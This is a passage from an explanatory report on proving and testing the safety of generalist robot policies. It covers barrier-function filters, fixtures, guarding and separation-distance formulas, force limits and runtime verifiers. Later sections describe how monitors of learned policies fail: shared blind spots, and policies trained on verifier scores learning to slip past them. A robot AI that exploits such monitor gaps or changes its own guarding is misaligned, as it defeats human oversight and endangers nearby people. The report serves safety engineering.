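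The indoor rules also have a gap. The robot can only turn left, turn right or drive forward, and the rules forbid all three if the three leftmost and three rightmost rays all read under 20 centimetres, as they might in a narrow passage. A shield needs a permitted action to fall back on, so someone has to show that one always exists.

### Filtering actions with a barrier

Control engineers handle this with a control barrier function, a measure of how far the machine is from danger. Suppose an arm has to stay at least half a metre from a person. If d is now the distance between them in metres, the barrier function is h = d − 0.5, which is positive when the arm is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

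dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets the arm approach quickly from far away but ever more slowly near the limit. It guarantees that h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), so h cannot become negative if it starts positive.

If the person stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, then dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α set to 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, at up to 0.2 metres per second from 0.6 metres, and not at all from 0.5 metres. If a policy commands 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second.

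If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the limit becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.5) − 1.6. The arm then has to stop when the person is 1.3 metres away and back off at 0.6 metres per second or more when they are one metre away. If there is a wall behind the arm, or it cannot reverse that fast, no permitted action exists and the guarantee fails. The designer has to rule out such cases beforehand, for example by making the arm slow down earlier or by fencing off the approach.

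Nothing in the calculation depends on the task, which makes such a filter attractive for generalists.

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) applies a related filter, ATACOM, to the actions a generalist policy proposes. ATACOM needs the robot's state, equations for how actions change that state, and each safety condition written as a smooth function g that must not exceed zero. It uses these to work out which directions of movement keep the robot within the constraints, and converts every proposed action into a movement in those directions. If the policy's actions would drive an arm into a table, ATACOM would make the arm slide along the surface instead.

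The team tested this on air hockey, in which a fast-moving arm hits a puck into a goal. They fine-tuned Octo, an open-source generalist policy, on expert demonstrations. The constraints required the tool to stay on the table's surface, the rest of the arm to stay clear of the table, and every joint to stay within its range. Without ATACOM, Octo violated these constraints heavily, even though all the demonstrations were safe. Further training made the violations worse. With ATACOM, Octo stayed within the constraints at every stage of training.

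The filter did not seem to hurt performance. Tölle and colleagues found a higher success rate with it than without it, while *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), which covers the same method, found little difference. But air hockey is a single task with a table in a known position. Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that writing all the constraints for a given scene can be demanding, and a household robot would face new scenes every day.

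### What the proofs assume

These guarantees depend on accurate sensors. On the real FEARL robot, when a laser ray returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of three metres. A surface that reflects the beam away could therefore look like open floor, and S could drive into it without breaking any rule. A safety function should instead treat a missing reading as an obstacle. The laser also scans a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a tabletop that juts out above.

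These proofs also depend on a correct model of motion. The barrier calculation assumes that the arm reaches its commanded speed at once. A real arm with a heavy load takes time to slow down, and a person may move faster than 1.6 metres per second. Designers can add margins for both. However, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, records a concern that planning for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

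A proof does not end testing, because only measurement can show that these assumptions hold. But engineers can measure stopping times and sensor errors once for each robot body, and the results apply to every task and remain valid when the policy's weights change. For collisions, this could replace much of the task-by-task testing that a generalist would otherwise need.

Finally, the constraint has to be expressed in quantities that the robot measures. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties because they usually have no analytical form. "Do not mix bleach and ammonia" is easy to write as a logical rule that forbids pouring if the glass contains bleach and the sink contains ammonia. But the robot has no direct measurement of what is in the glass. If it used an image classifier to identify the liquid, an engineer could prove that it never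 pours when the classifier's output is "bleach". The proof would be valid, but the robot could still pour bleach into the ammonia if the classifier mislabeled it as water.

The manufacturer could instead use a cruder rule that forbids the robot to tilt any open container by more than 20 degrees. The joint sensors can measure the tilt, and a filter can enforce the limit. This would prevent the robot from pouring bleach into ammonia, but also from pouring a glass of water.

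### Can a learned filter reach further?

Some researchers are trying to avoid this trade-off by learning the constraint from examples. Their starting point is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding states from which failure is already unavoidable. A robot that carries a full glass at two metres per second, ten centimetres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but no braking will save the glass. If h(s) is the margin of safety in state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, then

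V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

gives the worst margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative V means that it is too late.

Classical reachability analysis needs a state with few variables, known dynamics and a hand-written failure set. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) relaxes all three requirements. The robot learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a "latent" state and predicts how that state will change. A classifier trained on labelled examples marks which latent states are failures. A safety filter can then anticipate failures such as a bag spilling its contents, which are easy to see but very hard to describe with equations.

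*When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that the failure classifier, the function V, the policy that steers away from danger and the world model they rely on are all learned. A positive V therefore predicts that the robot is safe but does not prove it.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, describe a single filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language, such as "avoid the milk box". They tested it on a simulated arm in 50 scenes per task. When the arm moved a block, the filter cut the share of runs with a forbidden collision from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm wiped a table, that share fell only from 84% to 72%.

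Poor vision explains only part of this. Even when the filter received exact object positions instead of camera images, it allowed collisions in 46% of block-moving runs and 48% of wiping runs. Using a separate filter for each object lowered the wiping figure to 18% but did not improve block-moving. In another test of the block-moving filter, the rate of collisions with the object it was set to avoid rose from 26% to 52% when the objects were unfamiliar. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter provides no guarantees.

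Their filter also learned a narrower definition of danger than its language input suggests. During training, the simulator calculated failure from distances between objects because the vision-language models the team tried could not judge it reliably enough. The results therefore provide little evidence about semantic hazards. Even a much better latent filter could learn only distinctions that appear in its inputs, so with cameras alone it could not tell bleach from water either.

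Learned filters may well improve, and one that prevents half of all spills is useful. But without a proof, a manufacturer has to test a learned filter for as long as it would test a policy with the same permitted failure rate, and repeat the tests after retraining the filter.

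## How do fixtures and guarding reduce what must be proved?

Engineers who cannot prove much about a controller can change its surroundings so that less depends on it. A fixture, such as a clamp or a shaped tray, holds a part in a known place. Guarding keeps people away from the moving arm, or limits how hard the arm can hit them.

### One position and a tolerance

*A Unified Control Architecture for Macro-Micro Manipulation* (2026) includes a common assembly test in which a robot puts a 16 mm peg into a 16.8 mm hole. An upright peg goes in if its centre is within 0.4 mm of the hole's centre. If a fixture holds the part upright and to within 0.1 mm in each horizontal direction, and the arm returns to a stored position to within 0.05 mm, the combined error is at most 0.15 mm in each direction, or 0.21 mm diagonally, so the peg always fits. An engineer can establish this with gauge measurements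 and arithmetic.

Without a fixture, the errors are much larger. In *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025), the trials start with errors of up to 5 mm in each direction and 5 degrees about each axis, for clearances of 0.1 to 1.0 mm. The centre of the 16.8 mm hole could therefore be anywhere in a square 10 mm across. Even with no tilt, an arm that simply moved down where it expected the hole would succeed about once in 200 attempts. The robot has to search for the hole, and somebody has to show that the search works. Testing it every 0.2 mm across the square takes 2,601 positions. Testing 11 angles of tilt about each horizontal axis at every position brings the total to about 315,000 conditions, without any variation in lighting.

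The fixture also lets a specialist controller work without a camera, which makes a proof feasible. A VLA still acts on images, so the fixture only makes those images more alike and shortens the tests.

Parts still vary in size even when their position is fixed. *A robust and compliant robotic assembly control strategy* (2025) describes pegs and holes that are nominally 10 mm wide, with a manufacturing tolerance of ±0.02 mm. The widest peg is therefore 0.04 mm wider than the narrowest hole, and no clamp can correct that. The controller has to detect the resistance and stop pushing before something breaks.

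Fixtures also change with use. Deepak Jayaraj, an engineering executive at an agricultural robotics company, warns that reference points on fixtures shift after the customer has accepted the system, and that tooling wears (Jayaraj (2026), in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*). A policy may then repeat the same motion it produced in acceptance testing and still miss its target. If a safety case relies on the 0.1 mm tolerance, someone has to keep checking that the tolerance still holds.

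Touch can partly replace a fixture. *Robust Peg-in-Hole Assembly under Uncertainties via Compliant and Interactive Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2025) presents a robot that finds the hole by bumping the peg against its surroundings, then holds the tilted peg against a corner of the hole while it refines the insertion. Each step narrows the range of possible positions. The method involves no learning, so an assessor can examine the steps, but must still check that the contact forces are safe for the part.

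### Keeping people away from the arm

A fence is the simplest guard. It separates people from the stacking arm whatever the arm does, as long as nobody can reach over or through the fence and opening the gate stops the drives before anyone can get to the arm.

A light curtain replaces part of the fence with a row of light beams. When something interrupts a beam, the arm stops. The curtain has to stand far enough away that a person who walks through it cannot reach the arm before it stops. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the standard formula:

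S = K × T + C.

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the total time from when the beam is broken until the arm stops. C allows for how far a hand can get through before the curtain detects it, and equals 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If T is half a second and d is 30, the distance is 800 + 128 millimetres, or about 0.93 metres.

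### The separation distance

Speed-and-separation monitoring removes the fixed boundary. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance from them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 puts the formula for that distance in a binding annex, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, write it for constant speeds and steady braking as

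S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r.

In the example, a person walks at v_h = 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at v_r = 1 metre per second. The system takes T_r = 0.2 seconds to react. The robot then brakes at a = 2 metres per second squared, so it stops after another T_s = 0.5 seconds.

| Part of the formula | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.12 m |
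| v_r T_r | The robot moves before it starts braking | 0.20 m |
| v_r²/(2a) | The robot moves while braking | 0.25 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Reach past the sensor, and errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.33 m |
| Total | | 1.90 m |

This robot would be too close at a workstation with only 1.5 metres available. Either slowing it to 0.72 metres per second or fitting brakes twice as strong would solve the problem.

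The robot can run above the lower speed when nobody is nearby. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the warning field begins 2.9 metres from the robot and the protective field begins 1.9 metres from it, the robot runs at half speed when the person is 2.4 metres away.

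The formula does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions or what task it is doing. The 1.90 metre distance is the same for a hand-written stacking program and for a VLA that misinterprets its instruction, as long as the robot never exceeds 1 metre per second, brakes as hard as assumed, and has sensors that detect the person in time. Engineers can measure all of this, and a safety controller can enforce the speed limit. Guarding therefore removes most of the disadvantage of task breadth for injuries caused by the moving arm.

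### When the policy affects the stopping distance

That independence depends on how the engineers connect the system. Yang and colleagues count the model's inference time as part of T_r, and every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the distance. If a model that took two seconds to respond had to detect the person and trigger the stop, the required distance would grow by 5.2 metres. The scanner should instead signal the safety controller, which stops the drives without input from the model. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, guidance by Marvel and Norcross from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise assigns the monitoring to observer systems external to the robot.

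The distance also depends on the load, and a generalist may pick up heavy objects that nobody weighed beforehand. The integrator can calculate the distance for the heaviest load the arm can lift, which requires more floor space, or set the safety controller to block loads above a limit.

Walking robots are harder to stop safely. Ding and colleagues at Siemens put a light curtain across the open side of a cell where a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes. A fixed arm can stop safely when two switches cut its power, and in a Siemens reference design those switches fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. But a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over, so it needs a control policy to keep it balanced while it stops.

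The G1 took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, depending partly on where it was in its stride. With delays in detection and communication, the worst case was about 1.1 seconds. A person walks 1.76 metres in that time, more than the 1.5-metre width of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them. The formula still applies to a humanoid, but the stopping time now depends on the balancing policy. Ding and colleagues cut the robot's radio link 12 times, and it came to a balanced standstill each time. But 12 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%, and nobody has established a rate of dangerous failures per hour for the policy.

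### Limiting the force of contact

When people have to work within reach of the arm, the designer can allow contact but limit its force. For a collision in which the person can move away, Yang and colleagues give a simple estimate:

F = v√(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

Here v is the speed of impact, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m_H and m_R are the moving masses of the body part and the robot. If a chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and an arm has 10, μ is 8 kilograms. With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. Padding that cut the stiffness to a quarter would double the permitted speed.

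The estimate is only a first check. ISO 10218-2 lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures, and they expect separation to remain the better choice for many faster applications.

Force limits depend more on the policy than separation does. IBF Solutions explains that force limits matter most for broad contact and pressure limits for sharp edges. Pressure is force divided by contact area, and the policy can change that area by picking something up. A push of 20 newtons through a 20-square-centimetre pad is harmless, but the same push through one square millimetre of a knife's edge produces 2,000 times the pressure. An integrator who validates the stacking arm with its one gripper knows the contact area in advance, whereas the kitchen robot's contact area depends on what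 the policy picks up.

### Virtual fixtures

Some operations leave no room for a clamp or a fence, but software can limit the tool's motion instead. Such a limit is called a virtual fixture. In robot-assisted bone surgery, for example, the surgeon and a robot arm can both hold the cutting tool. The surgeon moves it freely inside a region planned on a scan, and the arm resists any movement outside it.

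Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, tested this in a randomised trial of 27 patients (28 knees). Surgeons used either conventional methods or the Acrobot, a robot with such a boundary. Every knee in the Acrobot group was within two degrees of the planned alignment, compared with 40% in the conventional group, but the Acrobot operations took longer. The trial measured accuracy and was far too small to estimate the rate of rare injuries.

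A surgeon is a generalist, and the boundary works without a model of the surgeon's reasoning. But it depends on the software having the bone's correct position. If the leg moves and the system doesn't detect it, the arm will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

Locating the boundary is harder when the surroundings are cluttered and moving. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a software keep-out zone around an object that a VLA-controlled arm was supposed to avoid. A depth camera supplied the object's initial size and position, and the zone followed the object as it moved. The filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. In simulation, it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, and raised the share in which the robot finished the task without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. That improvement is useful,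 but a designer could not use this zone in place of a fence because collisions still occurred in more than a quarter of runs.

### Harm that guarding does not prevent

A light curtain stops the arm when a person enters, but it does not stop an object flying out. Suppose the stacking arm loses its grip on a carton two metres above the floor while moving outwards at 2 metres per second. The carton lands 1.28 metres away, about 35 centimetres beyond the curtain in the earlier example. A solid fence would catch it. Gas from mixed cleaning agents would spread past both the curtain and the fence, and a separation distance calculated from walking speed does not account for how far fumes travel.

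A robot can also harm people through the product it works on. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* analyses a robot that fastens collars on an aircraft fuselage. Guarding protects the workers from the robot, but a badly fastened collar could still endanger people outside the factory. The manufacturer has to control that risk by inspecting the work, though a fixture may help by making the collar's position predictable. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the text of ISO 10218-2, excludes hazards from processing materials, including food, so even in a factory, a robot that prepared meals would need a separate argument that the food was safe to eat.

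### The cost in flexibility

Every fixture suits a limited set of parts. If the factory changes its carton or its peg, someone may have to make a new fixture, measure it and repeat part of the assessment. This extra work is minor on a line that makes one product for years, but it can remove the reason for buying a generalist if the line changes products every week.

Guarding involves a similar choice in the aircraft example. The paper compares a fenced robot, a robot separated from workers by fixed sensors, and an autonomous robot whose safety zone moves with it. A fence is the easiest to assess but ties the robot to one area, while the same collars appear all over the fuselage, some in places that are hard to reach. A moving zone lets the robot follow the work, but engineers must then show that its sensors can detect people from every position the robot may take.

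A home has much less room for fixtures or guarding. With the figures above, the kitchen robot would need a circle 3.8 metres across kept clear of people. At a quarter of a metre per second, the required distance falls to 0.92 metres, but people in a kitchen constantly pass closer than that. The robot could therefore work only in an empty room, with a door sensor to stop it if someone came in. It could do the washing-up at night but couldn't help someone cook.

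Some household fixtures are practical, though. A slotted rack keeps knives in a known place with their edges covered. A locked cupboard for bleach and ammonia does more than any rule about pouring, because the robot doesn't have to recognise either liquid as long as the family puts the bottles back. Each fixture removes one anticipated hazard, and the manufacturer has to rely on the family to maintain the fixture.

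### Could a generalist make its own fixtures?

A defender of generalists could reply that fixtures are expensive mainly because people design and install them. A generalist could design a tray for each new part, have a machine print it, bolt it down and run a simple program that relies on it. The factory would use the generalist during the changeover and a narrow controller during production.

This is a good use of a generalist because an engineer can check a tray's dimensions, material and clamping force without understanding the network that chose them. An ordinary switch under the tray can confirm that each part is fully seated, and the safety controller can block the production program until it does. The integrator would also have to review any new hazards the fixture creates, such as a place to trap a finger or a clamp that releases when the air supply fails.

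Installing the tray is still an open-ended task. The robot has no fixture while it bolts the tray down, and it may hold tools that the original risk assessment didn't cover. A factory can handle this by keeping everyone outside the fence during changeovers and having a person measure the result before production starts. A family has no such fence and probably nobody who can check the work.

The generalist should not have the authority to change its own guarding. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes software that helps without that authority. The software tracks where workers stand, calculates permissible speeds and distances, proposes new scanner fields, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. A wrong proposal does no harm if a qualified person rejects it. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025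 standard requires checksums on safety settings and protection against unauthorised changes, so an integrator can let a generalist suggest a smaller protective field but allow only a person to apply it.

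## Can a verifier catch a generalist's mistakes in time?

Neither a fence nor a force limit stops a robot from pouring bleach into ammonia. A person watching the robot might see the mistake coming and intervene, and a verifier would ideally do the same. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, define a verifier for robots as anything that turns a context and a candidate into a score:

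(context, candidate) → score.

The context is what the robot observes and its goal or instruction. The candidate can be the next second of motion, a finished attempt or a whole policy. The score can be a yes or no, a number or a range of numbers. In the kitchen, the context might be the camera images and the words "clean up", the candidate a plan to empty a glass into the sink, and the score an estimate of how safe that is.

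### Four sources of judgement

Wan and colleagues sort about 150 verifiers by who or what supplies the judgement. They compare the verifiers on availability (how few resources the verdicts take, and how early and often they come) and credibility (how strongly a high score indicates success at the task itself).

Human verifiers can judge almost any task, but every verdict takes somebody's time. In RoboArena, for example, people at seven institutions compared pairs of attempts without knowing which policy had produced which attempt.

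Rule-based and formal verifiers apply criteria written before the run. If a rule requires the gripper to close within 25 centimetres of the table, closing it at 10 centimetres passes by 15, and closing it at 30 fails by 5. SafeManip checks recorded simulations against safety rules about the order and timing of events. Such checks take very little computation, but they require the position of everything in the scene, which a simulator provides exactly and a real robot has to estimate.

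Learned verifiers are neural networks that output a judgement when queried. RoboFAC, for instance, takes a video of an attempt and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. The reliability of its answer depends on how closely the video resembles its training data.

Model-intrinsic verifiers use signals that the policy already computes. *SAFE* (2025) trains a very small network to compute a failure score from a VLA's internal activations. This takes under a millisecond, so a score is available at every step. However, the score describes the state of the policy and only indirectly the state of the robot's surroundings.

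Across the four families, Wan and colleagues find that verdicts become less credible as they require fewer resources and come earlier and more often. They base this on a pattern in the literature and did not measure credibility on a common scale. Rule-based verifiers are a partial exception, because a check that requires few resources can still be credible when the rule captures the task and the sensors are accurate.

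A verifier needs more credibility when it decides whether a robot's motion may go ahead than when developers use its scores to rank policies. Occasional scoring errors tend to average out in a ranking, but one blind spot in approving motions can be enough to injure someone.

Published accuracy figures can hide such blind spots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen models on 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen sources. RoboFAC's developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of their test videos showed failures. On a balanced set of 60 videos, the model labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

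The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes it classified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. On assembly tasks, where the outcome may depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to classify the attempt as a success. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but a model's output describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

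### Detecting failure during the run

Those models judged finished attempts, but a verifier meant to prevent harm has to raise the alarm before the attempt ends. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which runs two monitors side by side.

The first monitor, STAC, looks for erratic behaviour. Many learned policies predict a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so consecutive predictions overlap. A policy in trouble may plan to pass a cup on the left and, a moment later, on the right. At each step STAC samples a batch of possible action sequences and measures the distance D between the old and new batches over the period they share. It then adds up these distances:

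η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ.

STAC raises an alarm if η passes a threshold. It compares batches of samples because a policy with two equally good routes may pick either one at random, so two single samples could differ even when nothing is wrong.

The second monitor is a general-purpose vision-language model. It receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. It can detect when a robot is stuck or steadily doing the wrong thing.

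In a simulated task in which two mobile arms closed a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC alone caught only 44% of failures, and adding the second monitor raised this to 93%. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs, though ten failures are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 26%.

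The second monitor is slow because the model Agia used, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to reply, long enough for a person to walk 22 metres. Agia therefore relies on it only for failures that need no urgent response. He also says Sentinel detects failures as they occur, not before. This is early enough when a robot has stalled but may be too late when it is dropping a glass.

A more basic limitation is that both monitors detect only problems with performing the task. A robot that empties a glass of bleach into a sink of ammonia may move smoothly and finish on time, in which case neither monitor would raise an alarm. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that score safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

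### Setting the alarm threshold

Sentinel and *SAFE* set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose a developer records the highest failure score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these, 7.4. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%.

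The calculation works for any network and any pattern of scores, but it needs enough calibration runs. Agia calibrated the chair test on ten runs, so even a threshold set at the highest score guarantees no better than 1 in 11.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A run that fails badly might score 3.0 and raise no alarm. Agia points out that guaranteeing failure detection would require recorded failures as well as successes.

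It also requires new runs to come from the same pool as the calibration runs, a condition called exchangeability. An arm that stacks the same cartons every day comes close to meeting this condition, but a generalist breaks it whenever someone requests a new kind of task. *SAFE* calibrated its threshold on some tasks and tested it on others. In simulation, a failed run received a higher score than a successful one 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on unfamiliar ones. The detector therefore told failures from successes almost as well on unfamiliar tasks, but the guarantee about false alarms did not apply to them.

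Navasardyan and colleagues note that smaller changes, such as clutter, new lighting and reworded instructions, also make detectors of this type less accurate. They add that *SAFECAST* (2026) recovers part of the loss by training on deliberately altered cases. It may also be hard to tell when the condition no longer holds. Sinha and colleagues ask what could count as unfamiliar to a model trained on data from the whole internet.

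### How many alarms would be real?

In the box-closing test, a third of the runs failed, so most of Sentinel's alarms were real. A robot good enough for a family kitchen would fail much less often. Suppose its policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, and a verifier detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 100,000 episodes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
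| Policy fails | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Policy succeeds | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, just under 2%, are real. The verifier still lowers the rate of uncaught failures from 1 in 1,000 episodes to 1 in 20,000, provided that every real alarm comes early enough and the robot then responds safely. But if the uncaught failures were dangerous and the robot completed ten episodes an hour, there would be one every 2,000 hours, a rate 500 times the PL d limit.

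False alarms also cause problems. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would produce about 5,090 alarms an hour. If a remote operator spent one minute on each, the manufacturer would need about 85 operators on duty at all times, and they would find nothing wrong in 98% of cases. They would probably start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Conformal calibration would then need more than 1,000 successful runs, and the verifier would miss more failures because of the higher threshold.

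The 95% detection rate also needs evidence. Showing it with 95% confidence would require the verifier to catch 59 failures in a row. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes takes about 59,000 episodes to produce that many. Developers can stage failures instead, but Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector may learn to recognise traces of the staging. It could then do well in the test but miss the failures that happen in people's homes.

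### Checking for semantic hazards

To catch a dangerous action that the robot carries out perfectly, a verifier has to judge what the action means. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this ability called ASIMOV, which asks a model whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some situations are photographs of homes and offices edited to include a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. Others come from American hospital records of injuries. In one, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway and considers leaving without putting up a warning sign.

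The team also tried to improve the models' answers with constitutions, lists of rules in ordinary language added to the models' prompts. A language model wrote the rules from hazardous scenes. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The language model then looked for situations in which a rule would give bad advice and amended the rule to cover them. These amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%.

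Even the best version therefore disagreed with people on about one question in six. Everyday requests may be easier than the test questions, some of which the team deliberately made harder, and models have improved since 2025. The score also covers desirability in general, so it does not show how many dangerous instructions a model would miss. One process generated both the test scenes and the rules, so a hazard it never produces would be missing from both. Rules derived only from images also improved answers on the hospital cases, which offers some reassurance on this point.

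An assessor can read a constitution, and a hospital or a factory can edit it to suit its needs. But a rule about identifying potential hazards is useful only to the extent that the model can identify them. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a larger structure around the policy. A monitoring layer assesses the robot's perception, plans and commands. A decision gate can then reject a plan or ask the user what they meant, and an action gate, a safety filter, limits the robot's motion.

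Their main example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A simple ban on hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it was still holding the pan. In their design, the monitoring layer instead marks a zone around the child that the robot must not enter, with a radius of 1 metre rather than the 0.3 metres used for avoiding collisions. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it around the child to a safer place to put the pan down.

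The proposal includes scenarios but no experiments, though its division of labour is sensible. Once a hazard is expressed as a distance to keep, ordinary control methods can enforce it. Recognising that the pan is hot and that the person is a child still requires an understanding of the scene.

### Who verifies the verifier?

If the manufacturer relies on a decision gate to stop the robot from mixing cleaning agents, the gate performs a safety function, and somebody has to certify it. To work in any kitchen and during any task, the gate must identify bleach in an unmarked glass, identify what is already in the sink and determine that the two react. Sinha and colleagues suggest that guardrails may themselves need to be "safety generalists". If breadth makes the policy hard to certify, it should make the gate hard to certify too. A second gate to check the first would have the same problem.

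The usual reply is that judging is easier than acting. Someone who cannot cook can still see that a chicken is raw. A verifier needs no motor skills, and it can reject doubtful cases, though this wastes some time. It also doesn't have to be as reliable as the whole system. If the policy fails dangerously once in 1,000 episodes and the target is once in a million, the verifier has to catch 99.9% of those failures. To show that it does, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 dangerous failures and find that it catches them all. Showing that a policy meets the target on its own would take about 3 million episodes without a dangerous failure. Engineers could stage many of the 3,000 failures in simulation or with coloured water.

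The evidence for this reply is mixed. The detector in *SAFE* has only one or two layers, but it detected many failures on tasks outside its training data. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models judge very well when success depends on visible movement of an object. But a job that is fairly easy for a person to do can still be hard for a model to judge from video. Their assembly videos were hard for models to judge, although they come from a collection in which human operators, controlling the robot remotely, completed 89% of the steps.

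Timing also weakens the reply that judging an action is easier than performing it. A verifier can easily see that a glass has spilled, but predicting that a particular grip will spill it takes much of the knowledge needed to carry the glass. Judging is therefore most likely to be easier when the robot can wait for the verdict. A verifier could take ten seconds to decide whether the robot should pour an unknown liquid, but it would not have that long once a hot pan began to slip.

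### Do the policy and the verifier make the same mistakes?

The residual rate of 1 in 20,000 depends on the verifier missing only 5% of the policy's own failures. If developers measured that 5% on staged failures or on another policy's failures, the true miss rate could be much higher. Suppose half of the policy's failures come from mistaking bleach for water, and a verifier that uses the same cameras makes the same mistake every time. If it misses 5% of the other half, it misses 52.5% of failures overall. The residual rate is then about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 1,000 without a verifier.

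Some of a verifier's mistakes are likely to overlap with the policy's. Kim and colleagues want guardrails to share no parameters or training objectives with the policy, and to share as little training data with it as possible. They concede that this is hard to achieve with large pretrained models, which may have learned from the same data even when different companies built them. Model-intrinsic verifiers are the most exposed to this problem because, as Wan and colleagues point out, a model gives a high score to a failure it does not recognise.

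Navasardyan and colleagues measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, two of Google's models, each misjudged about a quarter of the attempts. Both were wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one misjudged, compared with about 14% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote among the three best judges raised the overall score only from 0.76 to 0.78. The study did not compare a policy's errors with its judge's, though that overlap matters most for a safety case.

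Training can make a policy's mistakes overlap with those a verifier misses, even if they did not before. If developers reward the policy for high scores from the verifier, it learns to avoid the mistakes the verifier catches, and the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the verifier misses. Wan and colleagues add that such training invalidates a conformal threshold, because the new policy's runs no longer come from the calibration pool. The manufacturer should therefore keep at least one verifier out of training, measure how often it misses failures that the current policy actually produces, and repeat the measurement after each update.

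A different kind of sensor may help more than a second model. A chlorine gas detector does not depend on what the liquid looks like, so it would not fail for the same reason as the cameras.

### What a fixed task makes possible

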